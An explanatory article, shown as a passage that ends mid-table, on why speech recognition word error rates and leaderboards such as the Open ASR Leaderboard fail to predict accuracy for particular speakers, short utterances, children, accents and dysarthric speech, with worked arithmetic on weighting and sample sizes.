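# Why speech recognition benchmarks do not predict reliability for particular users and utterances

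## How speech recognition is scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, broadcasters use it to caption programmes, and companies use it on phone calls so that another program can act on what the caller said. Researchers measure its quality by counting the words it gets wrong on a fixed collection of recordings. On the best-known collections, the strongest systems now get at most about one word in twenty wrong. Yet similar systems often fail on short inputs that matter, such as a street name given to a taxi dispatcher.

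### From sound to text

A speech recogniser takes in a recording, which a computer stores as a long list of air-pressure values, and outputs a string of words. It first reduces the recording to a shorter list of numbers. For example, a system that Microsoft built in 2016 used forty numbers to describe the energy in different frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window of sound, starting a new window every ten milliseconds. An utterance is a stretch of speech given to the recogniser as a single input, whether it is a lone "yes" or a whole sentence.

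Sound alone rarely settles which words somebody said. Speakers swallow syllables, phone lines are noisy and many words sound alike, so recognisers combine two quantities. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, the report on that Microsoft system, write the combination as a product:

P(w) × P(a | w)

Here w is a candidate sequence of words and a is the sound. The acoustic evidence, P(a | w), is the probability of the sound if the speaker said w. The language prior, P(w), is the probability of the words before the sound is taken into account. The recogniser outputs the candidate with the largest product P(a | w)P(w) it can find.

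Suppose a caller says "call Anh", and the sound fits "Anh" twice as well as "Ann". If the training text contained fifty Anns for every Anh, the prior favours "Ann" by fifty to one, and the product of the prior and the acoustic fit favours it by twenty-five to one. The system outputs "call Ann", with no sign of an error.

On a benchmark, the prior substantially lowers the overall error rate. The Microsoft system generated up to 500 candidate sentences for each utterance, then re-ranked them with successively better language models. With one acoustic model held fixed, the error rate on a standard set of phone calls fell from 8.6% to 6.6%. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the next year's version, newer language models cut the errors of each component system by 22 to 25%, with no change in how the sound was processed.

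That gain comes from words that are easy to predict. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) examines errors made by a Microsoft recogniser and by professional transcribers on the same phone calls, using a separate language model to measure how predictable each error was compared with the words actually spoken. Both the recogniser and the transcribers tended to replace the spoken words with more predictable ones, and the tendency was stronger for the recogniser (an average difference of 0.38 against 0.23 on the paper's scale). For example, the recogniser wrote "jazz exercise" when a speaker said "jazzercise". The difference between recogniser and transcribers may be partly an artefact, because the language model used for the measurement resembled the recogniser's own.

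Most newer recognisers are single neural networks with no separate P(w), but they still have learned expectations about which words are likely. Some get these expectations from a large language model, a network that had already learned from huge amounts of written text and could generate text by itself. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of current systems with figures up to March 2026, found that six of the ten best-scoring recognisers on short English clips produce their text with such a model.

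### Word error rate

A test set is a fixed collection of recordings, each with a reference transcript: the human-made text against which a program scores the recogniser's output. The program lines up the two texts so that they disagree in as few places as possible and counts three kinds of disagreement. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is a word that nobody said. With N for the number of words in the reference transcript, the word error rate (WER) is

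WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

Take a caller who says "please send a taxi to the north gate at nine", which is ten words.

| Reference | please | send | a | taxi | to | the | north | | gate | at | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | please | send | | taxi | to | the | north | side | gate | at | five |
| Error | | | D | | | | | I | | | S |

Three errors in ten words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Each error counts equally, even though the missing "a" is harmless and transcribing the hour as "five" would bring the taxi at the wrong time.

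Because N counts only the words in the reference, insertions can push the rate past 100%. If the speaker says "yes" and the output is "yes I can do that", the four insertions are divided by one reference word, giving a rate of 400%. In June 2026, the *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard*, which compares recognisers on five Danish test sets, listed an average rate of 122.14% for whisper-base, one of the smallest models in OpenAI's Whisper family. One test set, with a rate of 276.28%, pushed the average above 100%, while the other four rates were between 64% and 100%.

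### Normalisation, and who decides what counts as an error

Systems can transcribe the same speech differently, for example by writing "nine" or "9", or by including or omitting "um". To keep these differences from counting as errors, a program rewrites the system's output and the reference transcript by the same rules before scoring, a step called normalisation. The rules that Srivastav and colleagues describe remove punctuation and capitalisation, turn number words into digits ("zero" becomes "0"), standardise spelling and remove filler words.

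Scoring choices can halve a word error rate (WER). In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) scored the output of an IBM research system under different rules. The system had transcribed Switchboard, a widely used set of American telephone conversations. The system's WER was 4.63% with the reference files as distributed and 4.39% with newer word-mapping files. After a professional linguist corrected the references without seeing any machine transcripts, it dropped to 2.72%. More lenient treatment of hesitations and murmurs like "uh-huh" took it to 2.30%. Much of this drop looks legitimate, because the script that built the official references had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said.

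The revised scoring rules also changed the ranking of commercial services in the same test. Amazon's recogniser had a lower error rate than Microsoft's under the original rules (8.25% against 8.62%) but a higher one under the revised rules (5.01% against 4.50%). NIST, the US standards agency that designed the test, also allowed research systems to receive each conversation already cut into utterances at the right places, whereas a real caller's audio is not divided in advance. Giving Google's service the same help lowered its error rate from 6.42% to 5.09%.

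All such figures also have a lower limit, because people disagree about what a speaker said. The Microsoft researchers cite a Linguistic Data Consortium count in which careful transcribers of similar phone calls differed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%.

### The claims of human parity, 2016 to 2017

In October 2016, Microsoft's researchers reported that their system had matched human accuracy in transcribing telephone speech. The test recordings came from a 2000 NIST evaluation and have two portions: Switchboard, which contains calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic, and CallHome, which contains open-ended calls among friends and relatives. Each portion has 40 speakers and a little over 21,000 words.

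To get the human figure, Xiong and colleagues added the recordings, without comment, to the weekly batch that Microsoft sends to a commercial transcription vendor. One transcriber worked from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. Both heard the same short, isolated segments that the machine received. IBM doubted the result and repeated the measurement more carefully with the transcription company Appen. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Three transcribers worked independently, and a fourth checked all their transcripts. The published human figure is the best transcriber's score.

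| Report | Transcriber | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, October 2016 | Microsoft system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| | Professionals, routine work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Saon and colleagues, March 2017 | IBM system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| | Best of three professionals, checked | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues, August 2017 | Microsoft system | 5.1% | not reported |

"Parity" thus meant only that the average error rates of a machine and of professionals working at their ordinary pace did not differ significantly on these recordings. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) state in Microsoft's follow-up paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, that the aim was a benchmark for industry-standard transcription and that more human effort would lower the human error rate. By August 2017 Microsoft had matched IBM's stricter human benchmark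 on Switchboard. It left CallHome for future work, and the best machine error rate there was still about 50% higher than that of IBM's best transcriber.

IBM's researchers also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data everyone uses, so a system may have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that the machine had a higher error rate on the four new speakers (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who had not trained on any of the speakers. The new speakers were probably just harder to understand, though a sample of four is weak evidence either way.

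The machine and the human transcribers also made different mistakes, despite their equal average error rates. Mansfield and colleagues re-examined the 2016 transcripts and found that people mostly left words out, while the machine put in wrong ones. On CallHome, the machine was 80% more likely than the transcribers to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or main verb. They could not reproduce the published error rates because the original normalisation was undocumented. Under their own rules, the error rates on Switchboard were 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for the transcribers, both about one percentage point higher than published.

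### The Open ASR Leaderboard

The most visible public comparison is the Open ASR Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face hosts. As of 27 March 2026, it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations on 12 datasets, in three tracks: English clips of under 30 seconds, longer English recordings, and short clips in five other European languages. Contributors submit scripts, and the maintainers rerun them on their own machines before publishing a score.

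The leaderboard ranks systems by macro-average WER, the unweighted mean of their scores on every test set in the track. Three hours of TED talks therefore count for as much as a hundred hours of financial meetings. In March 2026 the top system for short clips was Transcribe, from the Canadian company Cohere, at 5.42%. Zoom's recogniser followed at 5.47% and one of IBM's at 5.52%, and the top ten were all within two thirds of a percentage point of each other.

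A July 2026 comparison of speech models in gmagazine lists the eight scores behind that 5.42%. They range from 1.25% on clearly read audiobooks to 10.86% on companies' earnings calls, nearly nine times as high. Only one, 5.87% on speeches in the European Parliament, is within two points of 5.42%.

Nine months later, the leading scores were lower. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) puts Cohere's new model at 4.39% in December 2026, the best among systems that anyone can download and third overall, behind two commercial services with lower scores. The same article lists the March model at 6.26% instead of 5.42%, because the leaderboard had changed its recordings while the model stayed the same. The leaderboard had dropped the TED talks, an easy set, which gmagazine calculates is enough to raise the old score to 5.84%. It had also added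 private recordings in five accents, according to *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026). A separate ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which uses its own mix of audio, had a best score of 1.7% in September 2026, according to *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

### What a headline figure estimates

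Call the single average by which a leaderboard ranks a system, or a vendor advertises it, the headline figure. Some arithmetic shows what it can and cannot tell a user. Sort the inputs of a test set into strata, meaning subsets of one kind, such as short commands or calls from non-native speakers. If stratum k holds N_k of the N reference words, then

WER = Σ (N_k / N) × WER_k

The overall error rate is the mean of the strata's error rates, weighted by their word counts, whereas a leaderboard's macro-average gives every test set the same weight. A stratum that nobody recorded does not affect the overall rate, and one with 1% of the words adds only half a percentage point even if the recogniser gets half of them wrong.

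A deployed system has its own speakers, utterances and recording conditions, so its weights differ from the test set's, and it often has strata that the test set lacks. Even with the right weights, the average would describe the operator's whole traffic. A caller needs the WER_k for voices and requests like theirs, and the average is useful to them only to the extent that it approximates that rate.

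An overall word error rate can be far from the rate for a particular speaker. Microsoft's 2016 system scored 11.0% on CallHome, but when Stolcke and Droppo calculated the error for each speaker, two had rates of 37.5% and 64.7%. Both had shared a phone with someone who did most of the talking, while the system assumed one speaker at each end of the line. Because the two said so little, their errors barely affected the average.

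## What the test recordings contain

The weights in that sum depend on what the makers of a test set chose to record. In March 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard's main track, for short English clips, gave equal weight to eight test sets. Srivastav and colleagues list the source and speaking style of each.

| Test set | Source | Style of speech | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech "clean" | Audiobooks | Read | 5.4 |
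| LibriSpeech "other" | Audiobooks | Read | 5.1 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | Oratory | 3 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | Oratory | 5 |
| Earnings22 | Earnings calls | Oratory, spontaneous | 5 |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | Oratory, spontaneous | 100 |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | Read, spontaneous | 40 |
| AMI | Meetings | Spontaneous | 9 |

Four of the eight sets, which account for half of the headline figure, consist of people reading aloud or giving speeches. Only the AMI meetings consist entirely of spontaneous talk. Earnings calls, in which a company's managers present results to investors, fall between the two. According to *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which introduces a test set of call-centre conversations, earnings calls contain a lot of prepared speech, especially in the opening statements, and little back-and-forth.

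The leaderboard's track for five other European languages uses only read speech. The track for long English recordings is more varied and includes 159 hours of interviews by sociolinguists.

Read speech is popular because the makers already know what the speaker was supposed to say, so they spend much less on transcription. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* lists two drawbacks. People reading aloud produce few of the false starts, repetitions and hesitations of ordinary talk. Read speech can also favour systems with a strong language prior, particularly those built on a large language model that may have been trained on the text. This is a real possibility for LibriSpeech, because its source books are in the public domain.

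### What is missing

On the leaderboard, "short" recordings are those under 30 seconds, but a caller needs only a second or two to give a street name. None of the eight test sets is a collection of commands, addresses or codes, and none was designed to record children or customers phoning a business.

*mu-bench* (September 2026), a test set for voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations and act on them), describes the same gap in benchmarks more broadly. Agents on the phone routinely ask for names, account numbers, addresses and confirmation codes, where one misheard item matters. The large multilingual collections contain people reading scripts, the phone calls in Switchboard are all in English, and those in CallHome, which covers several languages, involve no form-filling. According to *mu-bench*, no earlier benchmark combined several languages, live phone speech and form-filling.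 Emphasizing this gap helps justify a new test set, but the leaderboard's own list of sources fits the description.

*Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, reviewed developers' evaluations of prominent recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 12 of 61 considered a diversity of accents. Even when a collection includes accented speech, the overall score may hide failures on it. VoxPopuli has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, so a system could fail on all the accented speech and its score on the whole collection would barely move.

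The leaderboard's private accented recordings add a little variety, since they include conversation as well as scripted speech. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced such recordings in May, but the default average excluded them at the time.

### How the makers of LibriSpeech chose their audio

What a test set lacks also depends on what its makers discarded. LibriSpeech, which supplies two of the eight scores, is a useful example because its makers documented the process. It contains about 1,000 hours of speech from LibriVox, a project whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. *Librispeech* (Panayotov, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes how they chose the recordings and divided up the speakers. *Learning from Flawed Data*, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), two of whom also worked on the original corpus, explains how the sound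 was aligned with the text.

The original recordings were whole chapters, 5 to 70 minutes long, and the book text did not always match what the reader said. These recordings had to be turned into short clips with exact transcripts.

1. They excluded genres with several readers, such as dramatic readings, and used a program to find other chapters with more than one voice. After inspecting the results by hand, they also discarded a small number of recordings with severe audio problems.
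2. An existing recogniser, trained on a collection called VoxForge, transcribed the chapters in segments of up to 30 minutes. An algorithm found the region of the book that best matched this rough transcript. The makers then cut the matching audio at silences into chunks of under 35 seconds. (They cut the test portions by a different procedure.)
3. The recogniser processed the chunks again, this time allowing only the words of the book, plus arbitrary speech sounds between words or in place of them. The makers dropped any chunk whose result differed significantly from the expected text.
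4. A second recogniser, trained on people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles, transcribed the corpus with the help of a language model built from the same books. The makers ranked the speakers by word error rate and split the list roughly in the middle. They called the speakers with lower error rates "clean" and the rest "other".
5. For the "clean" test set they drew 20 men and 20 women at random from the clean pool and used about eight minutes of speech from each. For the "other" test set they deliberately picked harder speakers, drawing them at random from the third quartile of the difficulty ranking.

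The third step removes chunks where the audio and the transcript appear not to match. In some, the reader skipped or changed a line, so the transcript would have been wrong and removing the chunk was correct. In others, the transcript may have been right, but the recogniser failed on the reader's voice. The filter cannot distinguish these cases. It was probably mild for LibriSpeech, because the recogniser was given the expected text and only had to check the audio against it.

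The later steps matter more. The "clean" label reflects how well a recogniser of the time understood the speaker, not how little noise the recording contains. Panayotov and colleagues say they wanted the clean half to have, on average, better recording quality and accents closer to US English. A speaker with a strong Indian accent could therefore be placed in "other" despite recording in a quiet room. Cohere's system had a 1.25% error rate on the clean set in March 2026, but a much weaker recogniser already understood the speakers in that set better than most.

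OpenSLR's official download page, *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, describes the other half as "more challenging". It is harder than the first half, but it also contains single speakers reading books, and no test speakers came from the hardest quarter of the ranking.

Other corpora have lost far more audio in this kind of cleaning. In figures compiled by Gao and colleagues, the third edition of TED-LIUM kept 452 of 540 hours, and Europarl-ASR, a collection of European Parliament speeches, kept 1,300 of 4,900, or 27%. Much of the Europarl-ASR loss probably came from the transcripts, which don't match the audio because officials tidy up speeches for the record. The loss is unlikely to be random, since officials change the text most where the speaker stumbled. *LibriTTS* (2019), a corpus for speech synthesis derived from LibriSpeech, lists such disfluencies among the causes of the mismatches it excludes.

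*CHILDES-Aligned* (2026) combines timestamps from several models to locate each utterance in old recordings of English-speaking children. Its general version has 501,880 clips, half of them 2.25 seconds or shorter, and its speech recognition version has 310,983. Compared with the general version, the speech recognition version has 88% as many hours of audio in clips longer than ten seconds, 65% as many in clips of two to five seconds, and 55% as many in clips of two seconds or less. Training or testing a recogniser on it therefore uses fewer of the one-word answers common in young children's speech.

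### The same error rates with different weights

Such choices set the benchmark's weights in the sum over strata. Deployment, meaning the actual use of the system, has a sum of its own. Write e_g for the error rate on stratum g, and w_g and p_g for that stratum's share of the words in the benchmark and in deployment. Then

benchmark error = Σ w_g e_g

deployment error = Σ p_g e_g

and subtracting the first from the second gives

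deployment error − benchmark error = Σ (p_g − w_g) e_g

A system's error rate is much higher for its users than on the benchmark when the kinds of speech it transcribes badly are much more common among those users than in the test recordings.

| Stratum | Error rate | Share of benchmark words | Share of deployment words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long read speech | 3% | 80% | 10% |
| Conversation | 12% | 20% | 40% |
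| Short commands | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Overall error | | 4.8% | 25.1% |

The benchmark error rate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8%. The deployment error rate is 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.5 × 40 = 25.1%. Both columns describe the same system, with the same error rate for each type of recording.

Short commands have a weight of zero in this benchmark, so the 4.8% error rate doesn't measure performance on them. It would be the same whether the system got every word of every command right or every word wrong, but the deployment error rate would be 5.1% in the first case and 55.1% in the second. The benchmark can also misrank systems. A rival with error rates of 2%, 11% and 60% on the three strata would do better on the benchmark, at 3.8%, but worse on the phone line, at 34.6%.

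The shares count words, and commands are short, so commands must make up most utterances to account for half of the words. If a command has three words and any other utterance has fifteen, five out of six utterances must be commands. An automated phone menu might reach that proportion, but a general assistant probably would not. The calculation also assumes that e_g is the same in the benchmark and in deployment. If the benchmark's conversations are calmer or better recorded than the users' conversations, the error rate for conversation also differs, and this is a second source of the gap.

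Whispering is a real example of a stratum with zero weight. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, who work for a company that makes dictation software, streamed recordings to eleven recognisers in October and November 2026 (*Beyond Word Error Rate*, 2026). On English messages read in a quiet room, Zoom's recogniser had a word error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7%, mostly because it left out 28% of the words, while OpenAI's rose to 8.8%. The whispered set was only 16 messages from one member of the team, so the size of that difference is uncertain. But on a public corpus of 107 people whispering, Zoom's recogniser and three others left out 7 to 31% of the words, while six others left out under 2%.

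### WildASR: measuring the missing strata

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates on many kinds of recordings that leaderboards leave out. Its test set, WildASR, came out in March 2026 and covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The recordings vary in recording conditions, kind of speaker, and form of utterance. The researchers work at Boson AI, which sells speech models and so has something to gain from showing that its competitors' products fail. None of the seven systems they tested is their own, but they published the recordings and code, so others can check the results.

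The seven models were Whisper Large V3 and GPT-4o Transcribe from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Qwen2-Audio from Alibaba, Nova 2 from Deepgram and Scribe V1 from ElevenLabs. Deepgram and ElevenLabs have since released newer models, so some of the rates below are for older models. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the error rate counts characters instead of words.

The reference recordings come from FLEURS, a set of people reading sentences from Wikipedia. The average error rate on these recordings was 5.7% across the seven systems and four languages. The same systems were also tested on recordings of spontaneous conversation, and then on versions of both kinds of recording with short bursts of steady artificial noise inserted. Each altered recording had three or five bursts of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, at most two seconds of noise in total, with all the speech left intact.

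| Average error rate of seven systems | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech | 4.1% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Conversation | 19.9% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Read speech with noise gaps | 6.7% | 13.2% | 10.0% | 12.8% |
| Conversation with noise gaps | 87.6% | 24.9% | 138.7% | 140.5% |

The error rate was almost five times as high on conversational English as on read English, without any artificial damage to the sound. Some of the difference may come from scoring, because the test makers had to choose whether to include fillers and half-finished words in the reference transcripts, and such transcripts also contain errors.

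The noise gaps had a larger effect, adding 2.5 percentage points to the error rate on read English and 67.7 points on conversational English. A test on read speech would have missed the problem almost entirely. The rates above 100% occur because the systems inserted large amounts of text. The gaps are artificial, so the result shows that the systems are fragile in this respect but gives little indication of how often a real call would trigger the failure.

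Simulating a telephone line did little harm to most of the tested systems. Passing the read English sentences through G.711, the standard coding for landlines, raised the average error rate from 4.1% to 10.4%, but nearly all of the increase came from Qwen2-Audio, whose rate rose from 5.8% to 48.3%. The rates of the other six systems changed by 0.6 points or less. Coding is only one of the differences between a phone call and a studio recording.

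The comparison of speakers covers only English and Chinese, and the ranges below run from the best of the seven systems to the worst.

| Speakers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
| Regional or foreign accents | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |

Every system has difficulty with children's speech in both languages. The two other English rows show that a group of speakers can be missing from the leaderboards without being hard to recognize. Older English speakers had lower error rates than the 4.1% average for read English. But the categories are broad. "Older" English speakers are those aged 50 and over, and the two largest groups in the English accent set are Canadians and Australians, most of whom presumably grew up speaking English.

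The samples are small, with 300 English recordings each for children and older adults, and the number of different speakers matters more than the number of recordings. The Chinese error rates also depend on the wording of the instruction. Across ten wordings given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, its error rate on Chinese children's speech had a standard deviation of 46.1 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 points in English.

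Filling such gaps with computer-generated voices can understate errors, although the voices are cheap and come with perfect transcripts. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on synthetic versions of the children's sentences and 21.7% on recordings of real children. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation.

The result closest to the taxi dispatcher's problem concerns short utterances. Tay and colleagues took 318 English utterances of fewer than six words, lasting 1.2 seconds on average, from a collection of YouTube audio. Word error rates ranged from 38.7% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 73.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, though both systems had scored 2.8% on the English sentences read aloud.

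The paper suggests three possible reasons for errors on short clips. A short clip contains little acoustic evidence, so a small mistake about where speech starts and ends has a large effect. With little context, a system with a strong language prior may continue with the words that usually come next. And many training pipelines remove very short clips or give them less weight, much as was done for the recognition version of the children's corpus. The second reason fits some of the published errors. For example, one clip broke off after "so Putin took the", and a system finished the sentence with an invented remark about the West.

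Human listeners had a 4.7% error rate on samples from the whole benchmark, so most of the speech is intelligible, but their error rate on one-second clips could well be higher.

The error rates on short utterances also need care because the set is so small. Its 318 clips have at most five words each, so the reference transcripts total no more than 1,590 words. One system responded to a clip of somebody saying "Yeah" with a 16-word apology that it could not listen to audio files. A single apology of that length adds at least one percentage point to the error rate, so a handful could explain a good part of the gap between the best and worst systems. They cannot explain the whole problem, since Whisper Large V3, a dedicated recogniser and not a chatbot, still had an error rate of 39.8%.

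## Which speakers are recorded, and how many

An error rate is also more trustworthy when more people recorded the clips, because a recogniser's errors tend to cluster by speaker. If it mistranscribes someone at the start of a call, it will probably mistranscribe them at the end too, since their accent, speech habits and phone stay the same.

Error rates differ a lot even among speakers in a narrow group. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that also transcribes hesitations, on five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. All spoke non-standard varieties of British English, and each wore a microphone on his neck in a quiet room. The average word error rate (WER) was 9.88%, but individual rates ranged from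 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine of the men had rates between 6% and 8.5%, and three had rates above 14%. The man with the highest rate had almost 400 errors in his five minutes.

Matthew spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off or repeated words. CrisperWhisper correctly transcribed 93% of the "uhs" and "ums" in the recordings but only 30 to 56% of the broken or repeated words. No single habit accounts for the errors. The man with the lowest error rate spoke nearly as fast as Matthew (5.7 syllables per second against 6.0), but he spoke clearly and rarely stopped mid-word. The true error rates may be a little higher than the published ones, because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output and may have missed some errors.

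Matthew's speech habits affect everything he says, so another five hours of his speech would have shown more precisely how badly the system does on him, without showing how it would do on a man who wasn't among the thirteen recorded.

### Averaging over utterances and over speakers

A speaker group is a set of people who share a recorded attribute, such as age, accent or first language. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compare two ways of calculating a group's error rate. The first takes the mean over all U utterances in the group:

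utterance average = (1/U) Σ_u WER(u)

The second works out a rate for each of the n people, and then takes the mean of those rates. Person i contributed U_i utterances, and the inner sum runs over those:

speaker average = (1/n) Σ_i [ (1/U_i) Σ_u WER(u) ]

Say a group has five speakers. Four of them recorded 10 utterances each, and a talkative fifth recorded 160.

| Case | Error rate of the four | Error rate of the talkative speaker | Utterance average | Speaker average |
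|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative speaker is hard to recognise | 8% | 40% | 33.6% | 14.4% |
| Talkative speaker is easy to recognise | 20% | 4% | 7.2% | 16.8% |

In the first case, the utterance average mostly describes one person. In the second, the average makes the system look good even though the system gets one word in five wrong for four of the five speakers. The standard WER formula, which pools all the words, has the same weakness and also gives extra weight to people who speak in long sentences.

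The utterance average suits an operator who wants to know what share of its traffic the system gets wrong, provided that the test speakers contribute utterances in the same proportions as its callers. Some researchers, including Sekkat and colleagues, who made a test set for the audio company Sonos, also prefer it because it is simpler. But it cannot show how well the system works for a typical member of a group.

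Averaging over utterances also makes statistical tests unreliable. Standard tests assume independent observations, but 160 utterances from one person are not independent. Treating them as if they were can make a chance difference between a few individuals look like a statistically significant difference between groups. Herron and colleagues suspect that two well-known studies of Dutch speech made this mistake when they reported significant differences between groups of only a few speakers.

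### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a recogniser does worse for one speaker group than another. She records n people in each group and averages the speakers' error rates. Let s be the standard deviation of error rates across speakers in a group, and d the smallest true difference between the groups that she wants to detect.

1. Each group's average varies by chance with a standard error of s/√n. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).
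2. She reports a difference only if the observed one exceeds z_a standard errors. She sets z_a so that chance alone would pass this threshold only 5% of the time.
3. The observed difference will sometimes fall below the true one. To have an 80% chance of passing the threshold, the true difference must exceed it by another z_b standard errors, where z_b is 0.84.

So d must be greater than (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives

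n > 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

Herron and colleagues set s = 0.15 and d = 0.1, meaning a typical spread of 15 percentage points between people and a difference of 10 points between groups. They consider these values reasonable based on their own data. They present the test as one-sided and report that it needs about 35 speakers per group, but that number is for a two-sided test.

| Test at the 5% level, 80% power | z_a | (z_a + z_b)² | Speakers per group |
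|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.645 | 6.18 | 28 |
| Two-sided | 1.960 | 7.85 | 35 |

A one-sided test looks for a difference in a direction the researcher has named in advance, for example that children have more errors than adults. For many groups nobody can name the direction with confidence, so 35 people per group is the better figure to plan with. Smaller differences take many more people to detect, about 141 per group for a gap of 5 points and about 883 for a gap of 2 points.

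Recording more from each person helps only up to a point. If t is the standard deviation among one person's utterances and each person records m of them, the s² in the formula becomes

s² + t²/m

Increasing m reduces the second term but not the first. The table uses assumed values of s = 0.15 and t = 0.30 and divides 1,000 utterances among different numbers of people.

| People | Utterances each | Standard error of the group's average |
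|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |

Treating all 1,000 utterances as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points in every row. With ten speakers, that makes the result look more than four times as precise as it is. Recording more utterances from the same ten speakers could not reduce the standard error below 4.7 points.

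Real collections differ as much as the rows of this table. *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, 2026) describes tests that the data science company DrivenData ran on several collections of children's speech. One of them, the Ellis Weismer Corpus, has 50,524 utterances from 131 children, or nearly 400 per child. Another, My Science Tutor, has 13,180 utterances from 1,371 children, or about ten per child. Under the same assumptions, the standard error would be 1.3 points for the first and 0.5 for the second, although the second has only about a quarter as many utterances.

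Some newer benchmarks prioritize recording many speakers. Voice of India, which Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues built from unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages, has 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people, an average of less than a minute each. By contrast, Appen, which supplied several of the Open ASR Leaderboard's private sets, gives their size in hours, such as 1.02 hours of scripted Indian English. An hour could hold fifteen minutes from each of four people or one minute from each of sixty, and only the second would give much indication of how accurately a system transcribes Indian speakers in general.

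### Measured differences between groups

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognisers on thousands of samples from Black and white Americans. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that a system got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. Race alone did not explain the gap, since the error rate for Black speakers from Rochester, New York, was close to that for white speakers.

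Those systems are now old, but newer tests have found similar gaps. One of DrivenData's collections contains stories told by 40 children aged three to five, 20 of whom spoke African American English. In mid-2025, OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 73% for these 20 and 55% for the others. KidWhisper, a version with further training on children's speech, had rates of 66% and 49%. If the standard deviation between children were 15 points, 11 children per group would be enough to detect an 18-point gap. Preschoolers probably vary more, and a standard deviation of 30 points would require 44 per group. The agreement between the two systems adds little evidence, because one derives from the other and both were tested on the same children.

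Age makes a larger difference than dialect in these tests. Wetstone reports error rates of 13 to 17% for children in grades 3 to 5 and 70 to 76% for toddlers and preschoolers. The older children talked to a virtual science tutor, while many of the younger ones talked to adults in a laboratory, so the setting may explain part of the gap.

Training on children's speech reduces the errors considerably. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents a model, released by the company in 2026, that was trained on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. On held-out recordings, its error rate was 31% for ages three and four, 11% for ages five to seven, 10% for ages eight to eleven and 5% for ages twelve and over. The last figure is hard to compare with the others because the oldest group's recordings consist of individual speech sounds. Even with this model built for children,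 the error rate for three- and four-year-olds was about three times that for ages eight to eleven.

Error rates vary even more among people with dysarthria, a disorder of speech movement that cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke can cause. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) ran eight commercial systems in September 2025 on recordings of eight people from TORGO, a public collection. The last column gives each person's error rate under AssemblyAI, the system with the lowest average for severe dysarthria.

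| Severity | People | Best system | Worst system | AssemblyAI, person by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 1.7%, 1.7% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% | 10.5%, 27.5% |
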